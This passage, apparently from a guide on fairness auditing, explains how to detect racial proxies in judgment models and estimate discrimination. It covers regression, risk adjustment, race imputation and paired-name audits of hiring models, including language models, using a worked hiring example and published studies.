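*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well an input reveals a protected trait, from proxy use, which is how much the input drives the model's predictions. A photograph of a face reveals skin colour, but a program that processes the photograph need not treat anyone worse because of their skin colour. Inputs can have proxy capacity by revealing a little about everyone's race or a lot about a few people's. The developer therefore needs to check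 separately whether the inputs as a whole predict race, whether any single feature occurs mostly in one racial group, and whether the model uses the information.

### Can the inputs predict race?

To find out whether the judgment model's inputs carry information about race, the developer trains a classifier to predict race from them and tests it on people who were not in its training data. The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a random white applicant, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The 99.6% for recovering gender from application embeddings was an AUC of 0.996.

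A classifier that predicts race from neighbourhood alone correctly ranks 64% of random pairs of one Black and one white applicant, because the Black applicant lives in neighbourhood 1 and the white applicant in neighbourhood 0. In another 32% of pairs, both live in the same neighbourhood, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. It is 0.60 with the certificate alone and 0.83 with both inputs.

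Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for the classifier as for the judgment model, so that the classifier can detect the same patterns. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a trait that equals the product of two inputs. A linear classifier would have difficulty detecting it, but a more flexible judgment model could. The developer should also measure the AUC on the kind of people the model will score, because correlations can differ between populations. Tschantz imagines one that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta.

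A high AUC shows only that the model could use race. If the evaluators in the hiring example had made no deduction for race, the inputs would still predict race with an AUC of 0.83, but the fitted model would give neighbourhood a weight of zero.

### Does one feature concentrate a racial group?

A low AUC can also mislead, because it averages over everyone. In a simulation in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, 1% of people had a certain value of a feature, and 92% of them belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population. The AUC was only 0.51, because the feature carries almost no information about the other 99%. A flexible model could still identify that 1%.

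The paper's author, Nirek Sharma, proposes a test for such cases. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The test divides a feature's values into regions and flags the feature if, in some region, the group's share is at least

T = B × p / (1 − p + B × p)

Here p is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the region must be among group members than among everyone else. If a group makes up 13% of applicants and B = 10, then T = 1.3 / (0.87 + 1.3) = 0.60, so a postcode would fail if at least 60% of the applicants living there belonged to the group.

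The formula corrects a problem with fixed cut-offs, which would almost never flag proxies for small groups. Flagging any region where a group's share reaches 95% is equivalent to a threshold of B = 19 for a group that is half the population, but about B = 614 for a group that is 3% of it.

In the hiring example half the applicants are Black, so at B = 10 the threshold is 5 / 5.5 = 0.91. Neighbourhood 1 is 80% Black, so the test does not flag it, although living there lowers an applicant's score by 2.3 points. Even applicants from neighbourhood 1 without a certificate, who are 86% Black, fall below the threshold. The test flags features that nearly identify someone's race, but label bias can travel through much weaker ones.

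A stricter setting, with B at 4 or lower, would flag the neighbourhood, which is four times as common among Black applicants as among white ones. Sharma leaves the choice of B to each organisation and suggests looking at the implied B of features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This risks making existing practice the standard. Regulators offer little help. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of how US lenders test for discrimination, one participant complained of "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance". Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power as courts learn more about particular variables.

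A high threshold makes more sense as a check for direct discrimination under European law, where a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected trait can count as the trait itself and the employer generally cannot justify using it. Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a nearly deterministic link. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin.

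Small regions also produce false alarms. In a dataset from the 1994 US census, everyone from Laos was recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there were only 23 of them. A developer who checks many features, regions and groups will find some extreme shares by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval. If the developer inferred race from names and addresses, testing whether address predicts race is circular.

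### Does the model use the information?

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define proxy use for models that add up weighted inputs. They look at components, meaning any part of the sum that one gets by keeping between none and all of each weighted input:

component = α₁b₁x₁ + … + αₙbₙxₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

association = squared correlation between the component and race

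influence = variance of the component / variance of the model's output

A model uses a proxy for race if some component of it reaches chosen thresholds for both association with race and influence on the model's output. Requiring both excludes inputs that the model practically ignores and inputs that have nothing to do with race. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05.

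In the blinded hiring model, the neighbourhood penalty alone has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 0.045, just below a threshold of 0.05. But the penalty plus a fifth of the certificate's weight has an association of 0.30 and an influence of 0.09, so the model fails. The unbiased score, 50 + 10 × certificate, has an association of 0.04 and passes.

Yeom and colleagues tried the method on two law-enforcement datasets. One came from the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The researchers could not inspect the police model, so they fitted a linear model to its scores for 290,085 Black and white people. The linear model explained about 80% of the variation in those scores. It contained only weak proxies for race, because components with an association of 0.05 or more had an influence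 below 0.01.

They also let the developer exempt one input as justified. The exemption covers a component only if what remains of it without that input is not a proxy, and if the component is not much more strongly associated with race than the input is. When they exempted gang membership, no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033. Gang membership therefore explains the stronger associations, but whether it justifies them depends on how fairly police recorded who was in a gang.

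Neither measure shows why an input matters. In the earlier example of unbiased evaluators, the developer had no record of certificates. The resulting model penalises neighbourhood 1 by 1.2 points and fails the test, with an influence of 1 and an association of 0.36, even though nobody treated Black applicants worse. Tschantz notes that a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but that it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

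### Why the model uses an input

Tschantz breaks the idea of a proxy into separate relations. Four of them are that the feature can reveal race, that the model uses the feature, that the model does not use race itself, and that its output is associated with race. Others are causal: using the feature produces the racial gap, the model uses the feature because it reveals race, or the model uses it because race is missing. In the hiring example, neighbourhood satisfies all of these relations. The certificate also contributes to the gap, but only 0.5 of its 10.5 points come from its correlation with race. Tschantz finds no set of these relations that is clearly necessary and sufficient for a feature to be a proxy.

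The causal relations are the useful ones for a judgment model, and Prince and Schwarcz's test checks them by adding race to the regression. Adding race removes the neighbourhood penalty but reduces the certificate's weight by only 5%. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) flag a feature if its weight changes by more than 10% and the change is statistically significant. Their rule flags neighbourhood but not the certificate.

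The developer has to run this regression on the evaluators' ratings, not on the blinded model's predictions. Certificate and neighbourhood fully determine those predictions, so adding race to the regression would change nothing. The type of regression also matters. Tschantz points out that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, splits the weight between two equally informative inputs, so an input's weight can fall when race is added even if that input is not a proxy for race.

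Huang and Hooker applied the test to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois, to see whether a zip code's measured risk was acting as a proxy for its racial make-up. The standard formula flagged no insurer, but it treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same premiums. With a corrected formula, all 34 changes were significant and 16 exceeded 10%. The correction matters to anyone auditing a fixed algorithm, but the 16 findings are less certain because the audit controlled only for risk and for being in Chicago, so it may have missed legitimate reasons for the prices. Huang and Hooker present the audit as an illustration.

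### Proxies made of several features

Weerts and colleagues illustrate complex proxies with a boys' school that began admitting girls. As more women graduate, attendance alone predicts a person's sex less well, but attendance combined with age can still establish it.

The second dataset that Yeom and colleagues used covers 1,994 US communities. They trained a model to predict violent crime rates from 90 inputs, after removing those that directly measured race. The protected variable was the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. The best single input had an association of 0.73 with this difference, but a component made of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another component varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, because other inputs cancelled most of its effect. Exempting any one input made little difference, since closely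 related inputs could replace it.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define combined proxies by logic instead of correlation. They start from an abductive explanation, a minimal set of a person's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. A feature is a proxy if, in some context, knowing it lets one infer the protected trait when the context alone does not. In their example from German credit data, the explanation for one man's good credit rating consisted of five features, including being single and wanting a car loan. Gender was not among the five, but no single woman had applied for a car loan, so the explanation could apply only to men. They count this as proxy discrimination.

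Unlike an average association, this definition can explain an individual decision. It also requires certainty, so even one woman with a car loan would invalidate the inference. In the hiring example, every combination of certificate and neighbourhood includes applicants of both races, so nothing would count as a proxy.

### Dropping or adjusting a feature

Most participants in *The Fair Lending Model* said they mainly reduced bias with "drop-one" analysis, removing one feature at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the required performance.

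Dropping neighbourhood from the blinded hiring model reduces the racial gap from 3.5 points to 2.2. Dropping the certificate instead also reduces it to 2.2, because the model then penalises neighbourhood 1 by 3.6 points, and 3.6 × 0.6 ≈ 2.2. The developer therefore cannot use the size of the gap to identify the legitimate factor. In this case the legitimate factor, the certificate, also happens to be the better predictor. It explains 88% of the variation in ratings on its own, while neighbourhood explains only 10%.

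Drop-one analysis can also miss a proxy completely. Suppose the data include a school district that coincides with the neighbourhood. Removing either one leaves every prediction, and so the 2.3-point penalty, unchanged, which makes each look harmless. Even when removing a proxy eliminates the racial penalty, it may remove too much. In the variant where evaluators deduct a point for a long commute, it also removes that deduction, which an employer may consider legitimate.

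Sharma's feature adjuster is meant as an alternative to removal. It adds a correction to the flagged feature, which it calculates from the person's other features:

adjusted feature = original feature + correction(other features)

Training looks for small corrections that reduce the group's highest share in any region. It requires data on race, but scoring new people does not. In Californian census data, the test at B = 3 flagged educational attainment, because people with the least schooling were disproportionately in the census category "some other race". For a model predicting high incomes, removing the feature reduced the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Versions of the feature adjusted with a neural network kept between 51% and 89% of that difference at all but the weakest setting, with stronger adjustments keeping less.

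The adjuster works on one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal race together. At B = 10, the neighbourhood in the hiring example would never reach the adjuster. Sharma also judges the adjuster by accuracy on the recorded label, which is a poor measure when the label is a biased rating.

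## Estimating direct discrimination from past decisions

To correct a judgment model, a developer needs to know how much the evaluators marked people down for their race. In the hiring example, this is 4 points by assumption. A real employer has to estimate the number, usually from the past ratings it used to train the model. The standard method is to regress the ratings on race and on the other things the evaluators considered (called controls).

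### When the race coefficient is a direct effect

In the hiring example, the developer fits

rating = a + b × certificate + c × neighbourhood + d × Black

and recovers the evaluators' rule, so d = −4. The race coefficient d compares Black and white applicants who have the same certificate status and live in the same neighbourhood.

The coefficient on race is only a difference between averages. Interpreting it as the direct effect of race requires two assumptions. The first is that the data include every factor that evaluators used and that differs between otherwise comparable Black and white applicants. Other factors can be left out without biasing the estimate. The second is overlap, which means that every combination of control values includes both Black and white applicants, so that they can be compared. A developer can check overlap in the data but has to argue that no relevant factor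 is missing.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, prove that under assumptions of this kind one can estimate the direct effect without a regression equation:

direct effect = sum over all combinations of controls of (share of applicants with that combination) × (Black average − white average within it)

The four combinations in the hiring example contain 28%, 22%, 22% and 28% of applicants, and the difference is −4 in each, so the sum is −4 as well. The two methods can disagree if the deduction varies between groups. Suppose the evaluators deducted 8 points from Black applicants in the two larger groups (certificate holders in neighbourhood 0 and applicants without a certificate in neighbourhood 1) and nothing from anyone else. The formula gives −4.5, but the regression gives −3.5 because it puts extra weight on groups where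 the races are more evenly mixed.

### Missing factors

Now suppose that the employer never recorded certificates. The regression can only compare Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood, and more of the white ones hold the certificate. The race coefficient moves from −4 to −6. This is omitted-variable bias, and its size is

bias = effect of the missing factor on the rating × (how common it is among Black applicants − how common it is among white applicants with the same controls)

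or 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2. The same algebra gave the blinded model its neighbourhood penalty, except that there the missing variable was race.

The bias can also hide discrimination. If 80% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants held the certificate, leaving it out would add 4 points to the coefficient, and the estimate would be zero even though the evaluators were still deducting 4 points from Black applicants.

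Developers can also use the formula to work out how strong a missing factor would have to be to fully explain an estimate. Suppose the data do include the certificate and the coefficient is −4. Someone who believes the evaluators are unbiased then has to name another factor for which the product is −4. For example, the factor could be worth 20 points and 20 percentage points rarer among Black applicants than among comparable white applicants, which would make it twice as important as the certificate. An interview might matter that much, but a typing test probably wouldn't.

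A common way to judge such claims is to compare the missing factor with the recorded ones. In *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022) point out that several popular methods for this have problems when the missing factor is correlated with the controls, and they develop one that avoids these problems. Such a correlation is likely in hiring data, where education, experience and address are all related.

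### Controls that hide bias

One way to guard against missing factors is to control for every variable in the data, which is called kitchen-sink regression. In the variant of the hiring example where the evaluators also deduct a point for neighbourhood 1, this regression gives a race coefficient of −4, compared with −4.6 without the neighbourhood control. The difference of 0.6 is the 1-point deduction multiplied by the 60-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white applicants who live in that neighbourhood.

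A developer who wants the direct effect of race needs −4, while one who has decided that neighbourhood should not affect decisions needs −4.6. The legal scholar Ian Ayres uses the term included-variable bias for the error of controlling for something that should not have affected the decision. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) consider it as important as omitted-variable bias in studies of discrimination, though researchers pay it far less attention.

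Ayres's example is *Griggs*, in which Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues model the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the same work. In their model, employees without a diploma are never promoted, and for the rest the chance of promotion equals their experience, which is measured from 0 to 1 and unrelated to race. If 60% of white employees and 40% of Black employees have the diploma, Black employees are 10 percentage points less likely to be promoted than white employees with the same experience. A regression that controls for the diploma estimates a gap of zero. This correctly measures direct discrimination, because the promotion decisions did not consider race, but it does not capture the harm that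 made the requirement unlawful.

Ayres thought that included-variable bias was a problem for measuring disparate impact but not disparate treatment. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, disagrees because evaluators respond to the race they perceive, which they infer from names, speech, clothing, addresses and other cues. Controlling for these cues makes the people being compared more alike in perceived race, which removes some of the contrast used to estimate discrimination.

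In an extreme version of the hiring example, the applications don't state race, and the evaluators assume that everyone in neighbourhood 1 is Black and deduct 4 points from each of them. The race coefficient is −2.4 without a control for neighbourhood and zero with one. Adding the control therefore hides all of the discrimination, even though the evaluators are acting on race.

Rose finds some evidence of this in an American survey that follows people born in the early 1980s and includes recordings of their speech. Controlling for education, geography and aptitude scores greatly reduces the wage gap between Black and white respondents. The same controls reduce the differences in skin shade and in how likely listeners are to classify a voice as a Black speaker's. If employers judge race by speech, the reduction in the wage gap would be 40% smaller after allowing for the reduced difference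 in how voices are classified.

Recorded race can also differ from the race an evaluator perceives. Rose cites a survey about first names by the sociologist Michael Gaddis. Birth records show that about 80% of children named Bria are Black, as are about 80% of those named Tamika. But almost 90% of respondents associated Tamika with being Black, while fewer than 30% associated Bria with being Black. Mothers of Brias are nearly four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have some college education. A developer can't solve this by dropping education from the regression, because education is often a legitimate factor too. A direct measure of perceived race would help, such as guesses from people who read the applications.

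### Risk-adjusted regression

It is hard to decide which controls belong when there are dozens of them, each with some bearing on the job. Jung and colleagues replace them all with a single estimate of how qualified each person is. They call the method risk-adjusted regression, because in lending and policing the relevant quality is a risk.

In the variant of the hiring example, the developer would predict every applicant's job performance from all the inputs, then regress the ratings on race and predicted performance. Suppose the certificate adds 10 points to performance. The race coefficient is −4.6 if living in neighbourhood 1 has no effect on performance, −4.3 if it lowers performance by half a point, and −4 if it lowers performance by 1 point, which is as much as the evaluators deducted for it. A racial gap in ratings that comes from neighbourhood is therefore excluded from the estimate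 of discrimination only to the extent that neighbourhood predicts job performance.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is armed, so the decision has a clear purpose. The records show whether the officer found a weapon and give the officer's reasons, such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements".

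The researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether an officer would find a weapon, using race and everything else recorded before the frisk. They used the model to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, including people officers did not frisk. Then they regressed the decision to frisk on race and estimated risk. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to those for white pedestrians.

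| Adjusted for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Adjusting for risk widens the gap because the white people they stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. The kitchen-sink regression narrows the gap because it controls for reasons like "furtive movements", which correlate with race but are weak predictors of whether someone has a weapon.

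Risk-adjusted regression measures direct discrimination together with the effect of proxies that the outcome does not justify, so the figure of 2.0 does not estimate the direct effect of race alone. Jung and colleagues demonstrate this with 10 million synthetic stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances and never on race. The kitchen-sink regression correctly found similar frisk rates for all groups, but the risk-adjusted odds were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The method therefore suits a developer who objects to both direct discrimination and unjustified proxies, but it can overstate the bias for one who objects only to the direct effect.

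The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how often decisions succeed, which requires no regression. If a bank's loans to Black borrowers perform better than its loans to white borrowers, the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. But suppose that white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank lends to everyone above 90%. Black borrowers will repay more often, so the comparison will wrongly suggest discrimination even though the bank applied the same threshold to everyone. Risk-adjusted regression avoids this error because it compares people at the same level of risk.

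The main weakness is the risk estimate. The model learns only from people whom officers frisked, and officers may have noticed something they did not write down, such as a nervous answer. If so, the people they frisked were more dangerous than unfrisked people with the same recorded details, and the model overstates the risk of the unfrisked. Researchers can get around a similar problem in courts that assign judges at random, but these officers were not assigned at random.

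Jung and colleagues instead tested how wrong the estimates could be. They assumed an unrecorded yes-or-no factor that could up to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could apply to any share of each racial group. Across that range, officers were still more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than equally risky white ones. To check that tripling was a severe enough test, they deleted 20 of the recorded reasons for a stop from their synthetic data, and the range of estimates still easily contained the true value. The finding would therefore hold even if a good deal of information were missing, though an even stronger hidden factor could overturn it.

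The later version replaces the imagined factor with a single number that is easier to explain, the average difference between people's true and estimated risk. In a simulation of severe confounding, the difference was 0.7 percentage points, which is large when only 1.7% of frisks find a weapon. Jung and colleagues report that an error of that size could reverse the direction of the estimated gap in the precincts where nearly everyone stopped was non-white, but that the city-wide result was more robust.

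The method can't be used for many judgment models because it needs a trustworthy later outcome. Employers have outcomes only for the people they hired, and even those may be biased if they come from supervisors' ratings. Toxicity labels and preferences between chatbot answers usually have no such outcome.

### Discrimination before the decision

People reach an evaluator through earlier decisions, some of which may have been discriminatory. For example, a recruiter or a college may have rejected Black applicants. Critics of research on policing, notably Knox and colleagues in 2020, argued that this undermines the whole approach. If police discriminate in whom they stop or arrest, data on those people are already distorted, and controlling for facts that depend on race distorts the estimate further (post-treatment bias).

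Gaebler and colleagues reply that the objection depends on whose decision one is studying. Their example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report on an arrest and decides whether to press charges. The officer's perception of race may have affected both the arrest and the wording of the report. The prosecutor's perception comes later. One can imagine changing "white" to "Black" in the finished report, which would leave the arrest and the rest of the report as they were. Let Y(Black) and Y(white) be the charging decisions that the prosecutor would make under the two descriptions. The direct effect is then

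average of Y(Black) − Y(white) among people who were arrested

This definition also avoids the awkward question of what it would mean to change a person's race, since only the description changes.

To estimate the effect from past cases, researchers need overlap and a condition Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. This condition requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide under either description of the person's race. It fails if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that the researchers don't have, and such statements are more common in white people's cases. This is omitted-variable bias, so the same remedies apply.

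The researchers tested the argument on simulated arrests in which officers discriminated. They could estimate the prosecutor's bias accurately when the data included the officer's report, but generally not without it. They also applied the framework to charging decisions on about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county. Charging is a favourable case because prosecutors work largely from written files, which researchers can in principle obtain.

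Developers of judgment models often have the same application or tweet that the evaluators read, so less information is missing than in most studies of discrimination. But two applications are rarely identical, so comparable people of each race are harder to find.

The estimate deliberately covers only the decision being studied. If officers describe Black suspects more harshly, the harsher description counts as a fact of the case. Measuring the combined effect of arrest and charging would require data on the people whom officers chose not to arrest. Similarly, the −4 in the hiring example describes how the evaluators treated the applications they received, regardless of why fewer Black applicants hold the certificate.

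The framework works less well when one person makes a series of decisions, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force, because it is hard to imagine the officer's perception of race changing halfway through. Evaluators can create the same difficulty. Suppose they score "communication" before giving an overall rating, and 3 of the 4 points they deduct from Black applicants are lost because of lower communication scores. Controlling for that score shrinks the race coefficient to −1. The developer should control for the certificate, which the applicants brought with them, but not for a score that the evaluators gave after forming an impression of race.

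### When the data do not record race

All of these methods need to know each person's race, and many organisations don't. American lenders, for instance, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Regulators and companies therefore impute it, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname, taken from the census, and updates it with the person's address:

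P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

In the hiring example, 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in neighbourhood 1. If 30% of people with a particular surname are Black and 70% are white, an applicant with that surname in neighbourhood 1 is Black with probability 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%. In neighbourhood 0, the probability is 10%. Analysts commonly assign everyone to their most likely group, so two people with this surname would be assigned different races if they lived in different neighbourhoods. The formula also requires surname and neighbourhood to be unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near each other.

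In 2013 US authorities ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory car loans. The case relied on borrowers' imputed race, and critics questioned whether the method could support such a penalty.

The simplest imputation in the hiring example labels everyone in neighbourhood 1 Black and everyone else white, which is right for 80% of applicants. A regression of the original ratings on certificate and imputed race gives a coefficient of −2.3 instead of −4, because each labelled group includes some applicants of the other race. If the evaluators had instead ignored race but deducted a point for a long commute from neighbourhood 1, the coefficient would be −1, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they had discriminated by race. Controlling for neighbourhood wouldn't correct this, because neighbourhood and imputed race are identical.

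Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both kinds of distortion in real data. North Carolina's voter file contains names, addresses and self-reported race. They matched each of 1.85 million voters in the state's 100 postcodes with the most voters to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. They then imputed race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and ran the same regressions with self-reported race and with imputed race.

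The imputation gave 81% of voters the race they had reported, but it labelled 32% of Black voters white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white.

Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of this mixing by replacing each premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group. On these figures, Black voters paid $2.66 a month more than white voters. Compared with self-reported white voters, people labelled Black paid only $2.08 more, because many of them were white, and people labelled white paid $0.37 more, because some of them were Black. The gap between the labelled groups was therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the actual gap.

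With the actual premiums, however, imputed race made the gap between Black and white voters too large:

| Controls | Gap with self-reported race | Gap with imputed race |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The reason is that the errors were not random. The method tends to assign people to whichever group is over-represented in their area. For every 100 Black voters above a postcode's proportional share, the number of people labelled Black rose by about 22 relative to the true number. Postcodes with many Black voters also had higher premiums, so the people labelled Black lived, on average, in postcodes with higher premiums than Black voters actually did. The errors that remained after allowing for racial make-up and local economic conditions also correlated with the part of the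 premiums that race did not explain.

The results differed for other groups. Without controls, imputed race understated the gap for Asian voters ($1.77 instead of $2.04) and for Hispanic voters ($3.32 instead of $3.55). With full controls, both estimates for Asian voters were $1.18, even though a third of the people labelled Asian were not. An analyst who had only imputed race could not tell which of these results to trust.

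The premiums in this study varied only by postcode, age and gender, so the gaps reflect where people live and not direct discrimination by insurers. Errors tied to address are therefore unusually damaging to the estimate. When evaluators ignore addresses, as in the original hiring example, mixing should matter more and the estimate will probably be too small. Xin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found overestimates in some mortgage data and an underestimate in a study of loan approvals. They recommend using such regressions as a diagnostic tool, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the audit without revealing it to the company.

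### Signs of an unreliable estimate

Before using a race coefficient to correct a model, a developer should look for the following:

- The evaluators saw something that the data lack, such as an interview or a photograph.
- A missing factor no stronger than one of the recorded factors would reduce the coefficient to zero.
- The coefficient changes substantially when the developer adds or drops one control, and nobody has decided whether that control is legitimate.
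- One of the controls is a score or note that the evaluators wrote themselves.
- Many combinations of controls contain only a handful of people from one race.
- Readers who guess race from the files do much worse when comparing applicants with the same controls.
- The race data come from names and addresses, and the judgments vary by area.

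## Testing a trained model by changing racial cues

A regression on past decisions can always miss something that the evaluators saw. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment in which they present the same application with signs that the applicant is either white or Black and compare the responses. They have long run such experiments on employers, and developers can run them on a trained model at far lower cost.

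### The correspondence experiment

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications and randomly choose which ones suggest that the applicant is Black. In the best-known American example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. One résumé of each kind had a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other had a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones.

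Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names, an increase that could be due to chance.

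The résumés were assigned names at random, so the two sets were equally good on average, and no unrecorded factor can explain the gap. The experiment still has limits. Some employers may not have noticed a name or connected it with race, Black people without distinctive names may fare differently, and a callback does not always lead to a job.

An employer can also run the experiment on its own evaluators. If the evaluators in the hiring example infer race from names, they will rate the same application 4 points lower under a Black name, so the developer can measure the deduction without a regression.

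### The audit gap

When a model takes the employer's place, the experiment measures the audit gap, which is the average change in the model's output when only the racial cues in the input change:

audit gap = mean of [h(T(x, white)) − h(T(x, Black))]

Here h is the model, x is an application, and T(x, white) and T(x, Black) are copies of x with rewritten racial cues. A positive gap means the model favours white applicants. If the hiring model had kept race as an input, switching that input would change every score by 4 points, and the audit gap would be 4.

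The formula uses rewritten text for both copies, even when one could be left unchanged, because rewriting can leave traces such as stilted phrasing. If only the Black copy has these traces, they, rather than the racial cues, may change the model's output.

Most audits use names as the racial cue. Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth records for names that were much more common in one racial group, then asked 30 people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black names, even though the birth records showed they were distinctively Black. They also decided against using membership in minority organisations, because it might convey more than race.

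In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) accepted that risk because real résumés reveal a person's background in several ways. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, a few descriptive phrases and a closing clause about affiliations and languages. When they showed a sample to four language models, the models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but 48% of the time for the Native American versions and 8% for the white versions. Each group also had only one closing clause, so a difference between groups could reflect what the clause mentioned, such as the white applicants' alumni network and volunteer mentoring, instead of race.

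Varying the cues independently can separate their effects. Keita and colleagues did this for gender by pairing men's names with descriptions written for women, and the reverse. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary by 1.2–1.5% in three of four models. Using descriptions such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic" raised it by 1.0–2.5% in all four. An auditor who changed all the cues together would have attributed the whole difference to gender.

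The two copies of an application must mean the same thing, which is easy to ensure with names and hard with dialect. The developer must also check that both races get the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) broke this rule in a side experiment on the wording of instructions, which they describe in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with white names 3.43, which looked like a clear penalty. But their schedule had happened to put the Black names on weaker applications, which also scored 0.43 points lower than the others under the original instructions. When they assigned the names evenly, the penalty disappeared.

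**Scoring the pairs.** The developer should keep everything except the cues fixed, including the instructions, the settings and the order of candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender on the ranking, although they could not establish from the data which was really larger. Some models give different answers to identical inputs, so the developer should score some copies twice to measure this variation.

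**Computing the uncertainty.** For numerical scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with two different decisions matter. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white version succeeds and c the number in which only the Black version does, the audit gap is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs. McNemar's test then checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

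χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave language models 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 advanced only the white version in 953 pairs and only the Black version in 443. The audit gap is therefore 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and χ² is 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Each job posting appeared in four pairs, so the pairs were not independent. To account for this, the researchers also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points for the gap.

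A nonsignificant result does not prove that the gap is zero. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used an equivalence test, in which the researcher first chooses the smallest gap that matters and then checks whether the data rule it out. They chose 0.090 points on a five-point scale because an earlier audit had reported a gap of that size, and their hiring data ruled out anything above 0.084. To test the analysis, they also planted known biases in one set of rankings. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish a planted gap of 0.05 from zero.

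### Toxicity classifiers and reward models

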